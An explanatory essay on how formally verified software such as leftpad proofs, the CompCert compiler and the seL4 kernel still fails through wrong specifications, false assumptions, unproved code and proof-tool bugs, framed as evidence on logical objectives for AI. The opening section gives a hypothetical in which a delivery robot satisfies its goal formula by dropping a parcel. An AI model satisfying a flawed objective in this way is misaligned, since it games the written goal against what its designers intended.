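# Specification errors in formally verified software and what they imply for AI objectives written in logic

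## What a proof of correctness establishes and what it takes on trust

Formal verification uses computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program or design meets a written specification. The specification formally states what the system must do, along with assumptions about the system's environment. Engineers have verified compilers, operating-system kernels and cryptographic code. Some of that software has still failed because the specification was wrong or incomplete, an assumption was false, or unproved code sat next to the proved code. Some researchers write an AI system's goal as a formula in logic instead of using the more common numerical reward. The failures of verified software bear on whether this removes the risk of asking for the wrong thing or only moves it elsewhere.

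### A goal written as a formula

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward that its designers define. Suppose a robot should patrol between several points while avoiding obstacles. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives two reasons why a reward for such a task is hard to write: people find the resulting function difficult to interpret, and it may not match the true objective. A misspecification is a mismatch between the written objective and what its designers wanted.

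A logical objective is a goal written as a formula, usually in temporal logic, a language for statements about the order of events. The formula combines symbols that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is in region A", with operators that place them in time. *SpecRLBench* (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026), a collection of robot tasks, defines F ("eventually") to mean that something holds at least once from now on, G ("always") that it holds at every step from now on, and U ("until") that one thing holds at every step before another comes true. Another operator, X, means "at the next step". The learning system is judged by how likely its behaviour is to make the whole formula true.

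Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, give a small example:

F(A ∧ X F(B ∧ X F C)) ∧ G ¬D

The formula requires the robot to be at A at some point, at B at some later point, at C at some point after that, and never at D. The paper describes this as having to "loop around" these states in sequence without reaching the dangerous state D, but the formula requires only a single pass. A robot that visits A, B and C once and then stops forever satisfies it. So does a robot that visits C before A, as long as it then visits A, B and C in order. The repetition presumably comes from the setup around the formula, which includes a restart and a reward for each completed round. The formula could require looping if it were written as G F A ∧ G F B ∧ G F C ∧ G ¬D ("always eventually A" and so on), but that version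 drops the order of the visits. The slip is harmless here, but it shows how a precise formula can differ from its intended meaning, in a case small enough to check by eye.

A formula also depends on code, called the labelling function, that determines from sensor or state data whether a symbol such as "delivered" is true at a given moment. *Do It for HER* (2026) notes that programmers must implement this mapping separately. For the navigation tasks of Guo and colleagues, the code compares the robot's position with marked regions, and for a robot arm it uses contact information. If a delivery robot's labelling function sets "delivered" to true when the gripper opens, a dropped parcel satisfies the formula. Formalisation has then moved the misspecification from the reward to the labelling function. Whether logical objectives are still worth having is a separate dispute, and the history of verified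 software is the nearest thing to evidence on it.

### The form of the guarantee

Verification starts with a specification, which states what a system must do, and an implementation, the program that does it. *A Few Remarks About Formal Development of Secure Systems* (Jaeger and Hardin, 2009) illustrates the difference with the whole-number square root. The specification is the condition r² ≤ n < (r + 1)², which fixes one answer r for each n. Any program that always returns that r meets the specification, whatever method it uses.

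A proof is an argument, in small logical steps, that the program meets the condition on all inputs. Testing rarely covers them all. Hillel Wayne's *Let's Prove Leftpad* gives a contrived example of an addition function that subtracts when its arguments are 12976 and 14867 and adds in every other case. Testing random pairs of 16-bit numbers would take around 500 million tests for a 10 per cent chance of hitting the bad pair, whereas a verification tool would reject the function every time.

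Proofs about real programs run to thousands of tedious steps, so people write them in a proof assistant, such as Coq (now Rocq), Isabelle or Lean. Complex software may help find the steps, but a small core, called the kernel, checks the finished proof. As long as the kernel is correct, errors in the search software can't cause an invalid proof to be accepted. The kernel can be very small. *QED at Large* (Ringer, Sergey and colleagues, 2020) reports that Appel and colleagues tried in 2003 to find out how short a proof checker could be for one practical use, and ended with fewer than 2,700 lines of code.

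What comes out at the end always has the same form:

*If the assumptions A hold, every behaviour of program P satisfies specification S.*

The result is strong because it covers every case. This is largely why the test generator Csmith found 79 bugs in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two ordinary compilers, but none in the verified parts of CompCert, a verified C compiler. However, the result is conditional on assumption A, and proving it doesn't establish that A is true or that specification S is what anybody wanted.

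Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, define a proof as a deduction about a formal model of the system. A claim that the deployed system is secure is about the physical world, so only observation can support or refute it. Their example is row-hammer, an attack that changes memory cells without writing to them. Formal models commonly assume that only a write to a cell can change it. A successful row-hammer attack therefore compromises the machine even though the theorem about the model remains true. They do not conclude that proofs are worthless, and they quote an earlier formulation by van Oorschot and Cormac Herley that a formal guarantee concentrates the remaining doubt on the assumptions. This helps reviewers, who can stop looking for mistakes in the proved code and spend the time on the assumptions and the specification.

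A conditional also holds when nothing can meet its conditions. Jaeger and Hardin give an example in B, a formal method used in industry. Their specification requires a number v to equal both 0 and 1. Anything follows from a contradiction, so most B tools would report this specification as "100% proven". Trying to implement it exposes the fault, because no program can supply such a v. But some levels of security certification require a formal specification but not a formal implementation, so a contradiction could go unnoticed.

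### Left-padding a string

The gap between S and what people wanted is easiest to see in a very simple program such as left-padding. It takes a fill character c, a width n and a string s, and puts copies of c in front of s until the result is at least n characters long. With "!" and width 5, "foo" becomes "!!foo"; with width 2 it stays "foo". The function became famous in 2016, when trouble with a tiny JavaScript package of that name broke software across the internet. Wayne later invited people to prove an implementation correct in any system they liked, and counted 22 proofs in 20 systems.

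The usual specification has three clauses:

1. The output is as long as n or as long as s, whichever is greater.
2. It starts with the padding, which consists of copies of c only.
3. It ends with s, unchanged.

Write |s| for the length of s, v for the output, and p = max(n − |s|, 0) for the amount of padding. The clauses become |v| = max(n, |s|); v(i) = c for every position i from 0 up to p − 1; and v(p + i) = s(i) for every position i in s. The following program meets them:

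```
p := max(n - length(s), 0)
v := s
repeat p times:
    v := c followed by v
return v
```

The proof uses a statement that stays true throughout the loop: after i rounds, v has length |s| + i and consists of i copies of c followed by s. This is true before the first round, when i is 0 and v is s, and it stays true because each round adds one c at the front. The loop ends after p rounds, when the length is |s| + max(n − |s|, 0), which equals max(n, |s|). The other two clauses follow directly. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, the programmer writes the loop statement and the prover does nearly all the rest.

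The specification fixes the length of the output and every element in it, so exactly one output is right for each input. In *breaking provably correct leftpad*, Luke Plant ran several of the proved programs on strings he chose to try to break them, using hyphens as padding and a width of 10.

The trouble is the word "length". Unicode, the standard behind nearly all modern text, assigns a number called a code point to each letter, sign or accent. What a reader sees as one character may be several code points: "é" exists as a single code point and also as a plain "e" followed by a combining accent. Computers then store code points in smaller code units. The UTF-8 encoding uses one to four bytes for each, and UTF-16 uses one or two 16-bit units. Java strings are sequences of UTF-16 units, strings in Haskell and Lean are sequences of code points, and Swift counts the characters a reader perceives.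 Plant's results, as numbers of hyphens, were these:

| Input | Expected | Java | Haskell and Lean | Rust, as Plant ran it | Swift (no proof) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treble clef sign | 9 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Å, as A plus a combining ring | 9 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Hebrew aleph with three marks | 9 | 6 | 6 | 2 | 9 |
| "résumé", each é one code point | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| "résumé", each é an e plus an accent | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

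The treble clef is one code point but two UTF-16 units, so the Java program computes 10 − 2 and adds eight hyphens. The aleph with its marks is four code points, so the Lean program adds six. Only the Swift program, which ChatGPT wrote and nobody verified, met all of Plant's expectations.

The proved programs disagree, but that does not make any of the proofs false. Plant thinks it fair to conclude that at least one of the programs must be faulty, and he has a point in the everyday sense of "faulty". The Lean theorem covers lists of elements of any type, and "length" in it means the number of elements. Somebody has to choose which elements represent a piece of text, and the theorem does not cover that choice. The documentation of the unverified JavaScript package addressed it more openly, with a note that some characters count as two, which appears in the copy that spectejb keeps online in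 *left-pad*.

Wayne agreed with the diagnosis in *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice*, a reply published in his newsletter, Computer Things, in October 2025. People want the output to fill n places on the screen, but the proofs establish that its length is max(n, |s|) for whatever notion of length the programmer has picked, which is a rough proxy for what people want. Nobody had proved the stronger property, he explained, because a proof about the appearance of Unicode text would have to deal with a core standard of 1,243 pages. It is not even clear how to state the property, since five vertical bars and five capital Ms have the same number of characters but very different widths in many fonts.

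### Four places for an error

The trusted computing base of a verified program is everything that must be right for its proof to mean what people take it to mean. It includes the specification, the proof tools, the compiler, the operating system, the hardware and any unproved code. John Rushby introduced the term in computer security in 1981 for the components on which the security of a whole system depends, and Ringer and colleagues describe how it came to be applied to verified software. When verified software goes wrong, the error is somewhere in this base, and it helps to sort errors by whether they lie in the specification, an assumption, unproved code or a proof tool.

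A specification is in error when it requires the wrong thing, as with leftpad, or omits something its writers wanted. In Jaeger and Hardin's example of omission, a function returns the first element of a list, and its specification covers only lists that have one. A malicious programmer can make the function return a secret value when the list is empty, and the proof still succeeds. At the other extreme, a specification can repeat the program. *hillel verifier rodeo I leftpad* (2018), by UCSD Progsys, a group that works on the Haskell verifier Liquid Haskell, begins with such a specification of leftpad. Liquid Haskell trivially confirms that the program meets it, because the two are the same, and any mistake in one would also be in the other.

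A false assumption is a statement about the environment that the proof relies on but that does not hold in use. All the leftpad proofs rely on the assumption that the output fits in memory, and Wayne pointed out to Plant that none of the programs will pad "foo" to a width of 10³⁰⁰. Murray and van Oorschot give the example of an engineer who, before January 2018, could have modelled a short piece of code that checks an index before it reads from an array, and proved that the code touches only those parts of the processor's cache that hold its own variables. Researchers then published the Spectre attack. Many processors go ahead with the read before the check finishes and touch other parts of the cache, and the engineer's model would not have included this behaviour.

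Verified code nearly always depends on unverified code, called the shim layer, to connect it to the network, the disk and the operating system. The Rust column in the table shows an error in this layer. The verified Rust function takes a list of items, not a string, so Plant asked ChatGPT for a conversion and picked the option that turns text into bytes. Libraries raise the same problem on a larger scale. A program verified with Liquid Haskell, for example, can call ordinary Haskell libraries that nobody has verified.

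Wayne judges errors in the proof tool to be far rarer than the other kinds, but they do happen. In July 2026 Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), let a malicious program get a proof of any statement accepted, even a false one. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another way to prove any statement, this time without a kernel bug. Lean's logical definition of a text-slicing function gave an empty string for an extremely large position, while the compiled version returned the whole text. From this contradiction the firm derived Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The method needs an option called native_decide, which adds the compiler to what the user must trust. Lean lists this extra dependency when a user asks which axioms a proof uses. Admitted steps are also taken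 on trust. Most tools let the user mark a step as true for now and prove it later, and until that is done the proof has a gap.

The borders between these places are not sharp. Wayne's example is the classic bug in binary search, a method for finding an item in a sorted list. The programmers had reasoned about integers of unlimited size, but machine integers overflow when a sum grows too large. Wayne classifies the bug as a wrong property and adds that it could equally be called a broken assumption. A workable rule is to call the specification wrong if the repair would change what people require of the program, and an assumption wrong if it would change what they believe about the machine.

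The kind of error matters because each kind affects the guarantee differently. Plant's Rust result falls outside the guarantee but doesn't undermine it. He notes that with Rust's other conversion, into code points, the function would have matched Lean and Haskell. The theorem is still true and useful, and it applies again once somebody fixes the glue code. A false assumption means the guarantee doesn't apply for as long as the assumption is false. An error in the proof tool leaves it uncertain whether the theorem has been proved, which a second, independent checker can often settle.

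Repairs of this kind don't help with the Hebrew letter. Even with perfect hardware, perfect glue code and a flawless kernel, the Lean program still prints six hyphens, because the specification requires six. Every program that meets a wrong specification contains the same error, and further proof effort only makes the unwanted behaviour more certain. Specification errors are also harder to notice than bugs in a shim. Testers can catch a shim bug by checking the program against the specification, but when the specification is wrong, they have nothing written down to compare the program with.

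### Verification and validation

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that the builders followed the specification, from validation, which checks that the specification describes the right system. A proof assistant can do verification but not validation, because what people want is not a formula until someone turns it into one. Plant considers the reply that leftpad went wrong in its informal requirements, and that the remedy is therefore more formality. He answers that somebody still has to translate from ordinary language, and that errors enter during that translation.

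Formal tools can nevertheless help with validation. Ringer and colleagues work through a program that decides whether text fits a pattern, for instance whether "aaab" fits "any number of a's, then a b". Their proof depends on a definition of "fits", which could be wrong. They suggest proving that the definition gives the expected answer in cases where people already know it. They also connect their program to a theory of such patterns that other researchers had written independently, so an error would now have to be in both definitions to survive.

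In negative testing, one breaks the program on purpose to check whether the specification rules out the broken version. In a Northeastern University exercise on leftpad, students receive a specification that constrains only the length of the output, and they have to write an obviously wrong function that satisfies it, such as one that returns the right number of question marks.

This technique finds missing clauses, but the three-clause leftpad specification has none missing. The specification rules out every wrong sequence of elements, so a deliberately broken program would fail against it at once. Plant found the mistake by running the programs on six strings and comparing the output with how he expected it to line up. Even this check depended on his choice of inputs. He had meant to include a flag but left it out because flags, like most emoji and many Chinese characters, take up double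 width in a fixed-width font and would have made his reference answers wrong.

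## CompCert, a verified C compiler

A compiler translates source code that people can read into instructions that a processor can run. If the translation is wrong, a proof about the source code no longer applies to the program that runs. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) gives the example of Dafny, the language with a built-in prover, where neither the prover nor the people who review the source code catch an error in the code generator.

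CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved in Coq that most of its translation is correct. Xavier Leroy and colleagues published the first version in 2008, and the company AbsInt markets it under a 2014 agreement. According to the project's website, AbsInt got CompCert qualified in March 2026 for a computer on the ATR 42 and ATR 72 aircraft, the first time using a compiler earned certification credit for critical flight software.

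### The theorem and the path it covers

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, put the theorem into words. In outline:

*If CompCert manages to compile a C program, and the program never does anything undefined, the resulting assembly code has the same observable behaviour as the source.*

Observable behaviour means the program's interactions with the outside world, mainly its calls to external functions. The compiler may rearrange everything else. Undefined behaviour is any operation to which the C standard gives no meaning, such as reading past the end of an array. The 1999 standard has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, and the theorem does not limit what happens after a program executes one. Because the theorem applies only when compilation succeeds, a compiler that rejected every program would satisfy it.

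The meaning of "the same behaviour" depends on two mathematical definitions, one of what a C program does and one of what an assembly program does. CompCert's developers had to write both. They based the C definition on a standard written in English and the assembly definition for each processor on the manufacturer's manual.

A program passes through these stages on its way to the processor:

| Stage | What happens | Proved? |
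|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing and lexing | Macros expand and the text splits into words | No |
| Parsing | The words become a tree | Mostly, since 2014 |
| Elaboration | The tree becomes simpler and gains types | No |
| Type checking | A checker confirms the types | Yes, since 2015 |
| Translation and optimisation | The program passes through several intermediate languages down to abstract assembly | Yes |
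| Expansion | Pseudo-instructions become sequences of real ones | No |
| Printing | The instructions become text | No |
| Assembling and linking | Another toolchain, such as GCC, makes machine code | No |

For the proved translation stages, each intermediate language has its own definition of a program's state and of a single step. To prove an optimisation correct, the developers define when a state σ₁ of the old program matches a state σ₂ of the new one, written σ₁ ~ σ₂. In the simplest case they then prove:

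*If σ₁ ~ σ₂ and the old program can step from σ₁ to σ₁′, the new program can step from σ₂ to some σ₂′ with σ₁′ ~ σ₂′.*

The two programs therefore stay matched for as long as they run. Proving this can be laborious. Inlining, for example, replaces a function call with a copy of the function's body. *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination and loop-invariant code* (Monniaux and Six, 2021) reports that CompCert's version takes about 560 lines of code and 2,100 lines of proof.

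Parts of a verified compiler can stay unproved without adding to what users must trust. In an optimisation by Monniaux and Six, an unverified routine copies parts of a loop and returns the new code with a map from each copied instruction to its original. A verified checker then compares it with the original, instruction by instruction, and rejects the new code if they differ, so a bug in the routine can make the program slower but not incorrect.

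### Random testing with Csmith

In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested CompCert alongside ordinary compilers. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs that each finish by printing a checksum of their global variables. A script compiles the same program with several compilers, runs the results and compares the checksums. If one compiler's checksum differs from the majority, that compiler is probably wrong, so nobody has to work out the right answer in advance.

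The method works only if each program has a single correct result, so Csmith has to avoid undefined behaviour and results that depend on any of 52 choices the standard leaves to the compiler, such as the order in which a function's arguments are evaluated. It builds a program piece by piece, tracks what each pointer may point to, and discards any piece that fails a safety check. It also wraps arithmetic in functions that guard against overflow. The vote could still pick a wrong result if compilers shared a mistake, but the researchers never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output.

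Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. The commercial compilers did both within a few hours of testing. A version of GCC shipped with Ubuntu Linux miscompiled a comparison of 1 with 255, so that 1 was treated as the larger number.

CompCert had bugs as well. Version 1.6 miscompiled a function that returns the value of `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The expression in parentheses is 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the function should return 1, but the compiled function returned 0. An unsigned comparison would give this answer, because it converts −1 to the largest unsigned value. This bug and five like it were in the unverified front end. Leroy responded by extending the proof to cover C's rules for converting between integer types.

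Yang and colleagues tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no bugs in its proved middle stages, although they had found optimisation bugs in every other compiler they tested. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only one of these compilers in which they could find no wrong-code errors using Csmith. Regehr, who worked on the study, later ran a million random programs through CompCert 2.0 and another million through version 2.1, which he set to make heavy use of its new inliner. He found no wrong-code errors in CompCert, though the first million programs exposed a bug in GCC.

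This is strong evidence for the proved stages and weaker evidence for the compiler as a whole. Csmith was designed to stress optimisations, and in 2011 its test programs contained no floating-point arithmetic, unions or recursion. CompCert also optimises less than its rivals. Regehr turned off the optimisers in GCC and Clang for his comparison, and they then made nearly as few errors as CompCert. But CompCert produces faster code than they do in that mode, and he expected them to miscompile a few programs in a million with their optimisers on. The proof therefore allowed CompCert to optimise moderately without the usual errors.

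Testing also found failures that the theorem, which applies only when compilation succeeds, does not rule out. In a reply to Regehr, Leroy wrote that Csmith had found "a bunch of nasty missing cases" in the support for 64-bit integers, where the compiler stopped with an internal error.

### An offset too large for its field

Two of the bugs that Yang and colleagues found in CompCert came from its formal model of the PowerPC processor. The compiler had produced instructions like this one:

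```
stwu r1, -44432(r1)
```

A running function keeps its local variables in a stretch of memory called a stack frame. Register r1 holds the address of the current frame, and a newly called function makes room for its own frame by lowering that address. The instruction above makes room for 44,432 bytes by adding −44,432 to r1, and it stores the old value of r1 at the new address.

The instruction has only 16 bits for the offset. Sixteen bits can hold signed numbers from −32,768 to 32,767, so the processor has no instruction with an offset of −44,432. CompCert's model put no limit on the size of the offset, so in the model the instruction moved r1 by the right amount and the proof succeeded.

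The developers had left out the limit because they expected the assembler, which turns assembly text into machine code, to reject any offset out of range. It did, so the user got an error message instead of a faulty program. An assembler that kept only the lowest 16 bits would have turned −44,432 into 21,104, and the register would have moved up into memory that belonged to the calling functions.

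The error is a false assumption about the machine, because the repair corrects that assumption without changing the requirements for the compiler. The mistake is easy to repeat, and Monniaux and Boulmé report similar overflows in CompCert's later version for 64-bit Arm processors and in CakeML, another verified compiler. They warn that the assembler may not catch every wrong size.

### Errors in the trusted parts

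Monniaux and Boulmé examined everything that CompCert's guarantee depends on, including two modified versions, or forks, of the compiler. Several of the errors they describe were in unproved code:

- The front end got a rule about the scope of names wrong. A program declared a global array `t` of three bytes, then on one line inside a function declared a new `t` of four bytes and an array `s` of the same size as `t`. The standard requires the new `t` to count, but CompCert used the global one and made `s` three bytes long.
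- A fused multiply-add instruction computes a × b + c in one step. CompCert sometimes printed its arguments in the wrong order. If 2, 3 and 4 came out as 4, 3 and 2, for example, the processor would compute 14 where the program asked for 10. The compiler uses these instructions only when a programmer explicitly requests them, so the bug went unnoticed.
- CompCert-KVX, a fork for a processor made by Kalray, printed "nand" as "and", which inverts every bit of the result. Randomly generated programs exposed this.
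- The code that expands a memory-copying operation tested incorrectly whether two registers were the same. On four families of processor, the result compiled, assembled and linked without complaint and was wrong.

The assembler would have caught a badly formed instruction, as it did with the PowerPC offset, but it could not detect a valid but wrong instruction. Regehr's two million programs could not have exposed the copying bug either, because he ran them on x86, which was not among the four families.

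Other errors were false assumptions about what the final instructions do. A pseudo-instruction stands for a sequence of real instructions, which may overwrite some registers by using them as scratch space. CompCert's model lists the registers each pseudo-instruction overwrites, and the list was incomplete for three processor families. This did no harm at the time, because the compiler did not use the missing registers to hold values it needed later.

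This specification error could have done harm after an ordinary improvement to the compiler. When one function calls another, a register holds the return address. A function that makes no further calls can save time by leaving the address there instead of copying it to memory. Many compilers use this optimisation, but CompCert used it only on PowerPC, and only in part. On some other processors, certain pseudo-instructions overwrote that register, but the model omitted this. If the developers had added the optimisation there, Coq would have accepted all the proofs, and the compiled functions would have returned to the wrong place.

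The Kalray fork contained a subtler mistake. The processor has a load instruction that returns 0 if the address is invalid. The fork's developers modelled it as returning 0 for any address that CompCert considers invalid, such as one just past the end of a variable. But the processor checks only whether the memory page is accessible, so it may return whatever is stored at that address. An optimisation that relied on the 0 could have been proved correct but would have been wrong in practice. The developers fixed the model by making the result an unknown value.

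The notes for CompCert 3.5, copied in NewReleases' *Release 3.5, 2019-02-27* (2019), describe two more errors in processor models. One concerned how PowerPC interprets register 0 in certain memory accesses, and the other a flag that x86 sets when comparing floating-point numbers. In both cases the generated code was right, but it had been "proved correct against the wrong specification". These errors are also false assumptions about the machine under the rule used for the offset.

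Monniaux and Boulmé also found a specification error in the model of C. A bit field is a variable that occupies only some of the bits in a machine word. If a program wrote to a bit field in a word that had no initial value, the model treated the whole word as undefined, including the bits just written. The theorem therefore guaranteed too little about a program that C allows. Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no stage in CompCert that produced wrong code because of this error, but thought that someone could write such a stage and prove it correct.

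Monniaux and Boulmé found no problems in the proved code. Most of the problems they found were at the end of the compiler, where it expands and prints instructions, and they consider this the most error-prone part. It has many tedious cases that nobody tested systematically, and developers must keep the list of overwritten registers consistent with expansion code in another file. Ordinary testing would help with both. Researchers have put more effort into removing the need to trust the tool that turns Coq code into an executable program, although Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no bug in it that had affected CompCert's output.

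### Errors in Coq itself

The proof also depends on Coq. Monniaux and Boulmé cite an earlier finding that, on average, one critical bug has been discovered in Coq every year. One such bug affected data types with more than 255 cases and let users prove a contradiction.

They nevertheless think it very unlikely that such a bug has undermined CompCert. A developer would have to trigger it by accident, in code that looked harmless to anyone who inspected it. The resulting false proof would also have to be about a faulty optimisation that failed only rarely, since testing would reveal more frequent failures. This argument is convincing if developers are honest, but it doesn't cover anyone who deliberately searches for a proof-checker bug. Since 2019 it has also been possible to recheck all of CompCert's proofs with coqchk, a separate program that provides some independent checking.

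### Bugs reported since 2023

Recent fixes follow the same pattern, and none of those below corrects an error in a proved optimisation. The project's website describes version 3.13, from July 2023, as a minor release that repaired the unverified front end. The May 2024 release notes on NewReleases list fixes for a wrong instruction for setting up stack frames on Windows, an error in printing the name of an Arm register, and another offset that was too large for its field. AbsInt's *CompCert 3.17*, from February 2026, fixes the treatment of `switch` statements, mistakes in calculations done during compilation, and memory accesses in a form that 64-bit Arm processors don't support.

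Testing still finds far more bugs in ordinary compilers than in CompCert. *FeatureFuzz* (2026) reports 122 bugs in GCC and LLVM from 72 hours of random testing, 26 of them in the middle stages. These bugs are crashes and failed internal checks, so the figure isn't directly comparable with CompCert's record. *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (2025) offers a closer comparison, because nearly half the bugs its tool found made a compiler silently produce wrong code.

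CompCert's developers still test the compiler despite its proof. Monniaux, Gourdin and colleagues (2023), in *Testing a Formally Verified Compiler*, describe how they combine tests with proofs when they extend CompCert, and conclude that verified software may still need extensive testing. *Keel* (2026), about a verified proof checker for the Linux kernel, explains that such tests can check whether the compiled program, on real memory, behaves as the formal definition of the language requires, though they don't strengthen the proof.

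### Comparing the models with the world

People could find the errors in CompCert's models because C and the processors exist independently of CompCert. The C standard specifies how large the array `s` should be, and a processor's manual specifies how large an offset may be. People can also check CompCert against other compilers written to the same standard. In *An Executable Semantics for CompCert C*, Campbell made the formal definition of C executable so that it could run test programs, and found bugs in both the definition and the compiler.

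These references have limits. The standard has contained contradictions, and many programs depend on what GCC does in practice. Even two careful formal models of C may differ. Gernot Heiser, the lead designer of the verified kernel seL4, gave this as a reason not to rely on CompCert to complete seL4's chain of proof, because his team couldn't be certain that both projects made the same assumptions about C. For processors, Monniaux and Boulmé would put the most effort into checking CompCert's models against the actual platforms. Researchers have tested a formal description of Arm processors against Arm's own test suite, but CompCert can't use it directly because CompCert models the machine more abstractly.

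Even so, an engineer can usually settle a disagreement about CompCert by reading the manual or running the instruction. Plant had no comparable document for how padded text should line up on a screen, so he had to supply the expected answers himself.

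## seL4 and FSCQ, a verified kernel and a verified file system

The kernel is the part of an operating system with unrestricted access to the hardware, so a single bug in it can undermine every program on the machine. Because its designers decide for themselves what it should do, they have no published standard like the one CompCert's developers could compare their model of C with.

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that its designers kept it small by moving device drivers and most other services into ordinary programs. A program on seL4 can use an object, such as a page of memory, only if it holds a capability for it, a token that the kernel issues and checks. In 2009 a team at the Australian research centre NICTA finished proving in Isabelle that the kernel's C code behaves as a formal specification requires. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe this as the first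 such proof, to their knowledge, for a complete, general-purpose kernel.

### Three descriptions of one kernel

The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel:

| Description | Lines of source code | Lines in Isabelle |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract specification | None | 4,900 |
| Executable specification | 5,700 (Haskell) | 13,000 |
| Implementation | 8,700 (C) | 15,000 |

The abstract specification describes what each call to the kernel does, using sets, lists and trees. The executable specification adds algorithms and data structures. The team produced the executable specification by writing a prototype in Haskell and using a tool to translate it into Isabelle. Programmers then rewrote the prototype in C by hand to make it fast. The kernel also contains 600 lines of assembly code, which the proof does not cover.

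One description refines another if the second allows everything the first can do. To prove refinement, the team matched states step by step, as CompCert's developers did, but in the opposite direction, showing that for every step the implementation can take, the specification allows a matching one. They proved that the C code refines the executable specification, which in turn refines the abstract one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification. In the model, user programs can change anything they have access to, in any way, so the theorem covers both hostile and buggy programs. It also implies that, under the proof's assumptions, the kernel never crashes and every call to it finishes.

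The abstract specification allows more than most users would want. The scheduler decides which program runs next, and this specification lets it pick any program that is ready or leave the processor idle. A scheduler that always left the processor idle would satisfy it. The executable specification rules this out by requiring the scheduler to go by priority and let programs of equal priority take turns. Anyone who needs urgent programs to run first must therefore rely on the executable specification, which is longer and harder to review.

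Klein and colleagues accept a cynic's objection that a proof that code meets its specification shows only that the two have the same bugs. They reply that the abstract specification is a third of the size of the C code in the same notation and uses concepts that are easier to reason about. The proof also rules out whole classes of bugs, such as buffer overflows.

### Defects found during the proof

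Student projects and work on an x86 version had found 16 defects in seL4's C code before its verification began in earnest. The verification found another 144. These defects were mainly typos, misreadings of the specification, and code that programmers had forgotten to update after a change, but many could crash the kernel or make it insecure. For example, Arm's interrupt controller returns the value 0xFF when no interrupt is active, but one piece of code checked for a null value instead.

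None of these 144 defects came from a flawed algorithm, because the team had already verified the design. That earlier stage led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of the changes related to bugs in the algorithms or design, such as missing checks on user input, and the rest made the proof easier. The C verification led to another 34 specification changes that exposed limits of the implementation, such as the largest address space identifier the kernel allows.

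Attempting a proof can therefore improve the specification as well as the code. When the two disagree, a proof step fails and the team has to work out which one is wrong. But the attempt can't reveal a mistake that both share, or a requirement that neither includes.

The proof took about 20 person-years, compared with 2.2 for designing and writing the kernel. Nine of the 20 went into general tools and libraries, and the team expected that verifying another kernel in the same way would take about six. Later changes could also take a lot of work to verify. Adding single-use capabilities for replying to messages changed less than 5 per cent of the code, but reverifying the kernel took about one person-year because the change broke properties that other parts of the proof relied on.

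### Later proofs and the configurations they cover

By 2009 the team had proved security properties for a separate model of access control, but they connected that proof to the code only later. According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, integrity means that a program can't change data without authorisation, and confidentiality means that it can't learn another program's information without authorisation. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes the proofs of both properties, along with one for the fastpath, a faster route through the kernel for common messages. *The seL4 Verification Journey* (Andronick, 2022) reports that the project had more than a million lines of proof by 2022.

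The security theorems depend on the system's configuration. Integrity fails if an engineer gives two supposedly isolated programs write access to each other's memory. Confidentiality applies only between domains, which are groups of programs that the kernel schedules separately. To reduce the risk of configuration mistakes, the project also verified a program that sets up the capabilities from a written description.

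Another proof compares the compiled binary with the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler and linker. Keeping this proof working has been difficult. At a meeting of the seL4 Foundation (2023), committee members discussed how the project had lost binary verification through some mixture of changes to the compiler, the C code and the proof tool. They agreed to publish releases without it if those releases were clearly marked. Users of those releases had to trust the compiler again, though the binaries did not necessarily contain bugs.

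The proofs apply only to particular configurations of the kernel. The table combines a list from May 2026 in the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with later announcements in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 News*:

| Configuration | C code meets specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, i.MX 6 board | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, hypervisor mode | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
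| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, completed in 2026 | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V with real-time features | Yes, completed in 2026 | Not listed | Not listed |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, without the fastpath | Not listed | Not listed |

The seL4 project has not verified the multicore version of the kernel or the x86 hypervisor mode, which lets the kernel host whole guest operating systems. A buyer who reads only that seL4 is verified could easily end up using one of these.

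### The published assumptions

The project also publishes what its proofs take on trust, in the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume*:

| Assumption | Current position |
|---|---|
| The compiler and linker work correctly | Binary verification removes this assumption where it is available |
| The assembly code is correct, about 340 lines on Arm | Developers review it by hand |
| The boot code starts the kernel in a correct state, about 1,200 lines | The team proved an earlier version down to an executable design, but not the current code |
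| The kernel manages caches and address translation correctly, and this doesn't affect its other behaviour | Unproved |
| Memory behaves normally while the kernel itself is running | The team proved the conditions it believes necessary, but the proof doesn't force that list to be complete |
| The hardware works as the model predicts | Unproved |
| No device overwrites the kernel's memory | Engineers must verify the driver of every device that can write to memory directly |
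| The hardware model includes every channel through which information can leak | Known to be false; only the confidentiality proof needs it |

Like van Oorschot and Herley, the foundation sees an advantage in limiting doubt to a short list of assumptions. Other research groups have verified assembly code and low-level hardware management, so the proof could in principle be extended to most of the unproved software, though the assumptions about the physical hardware would remain.

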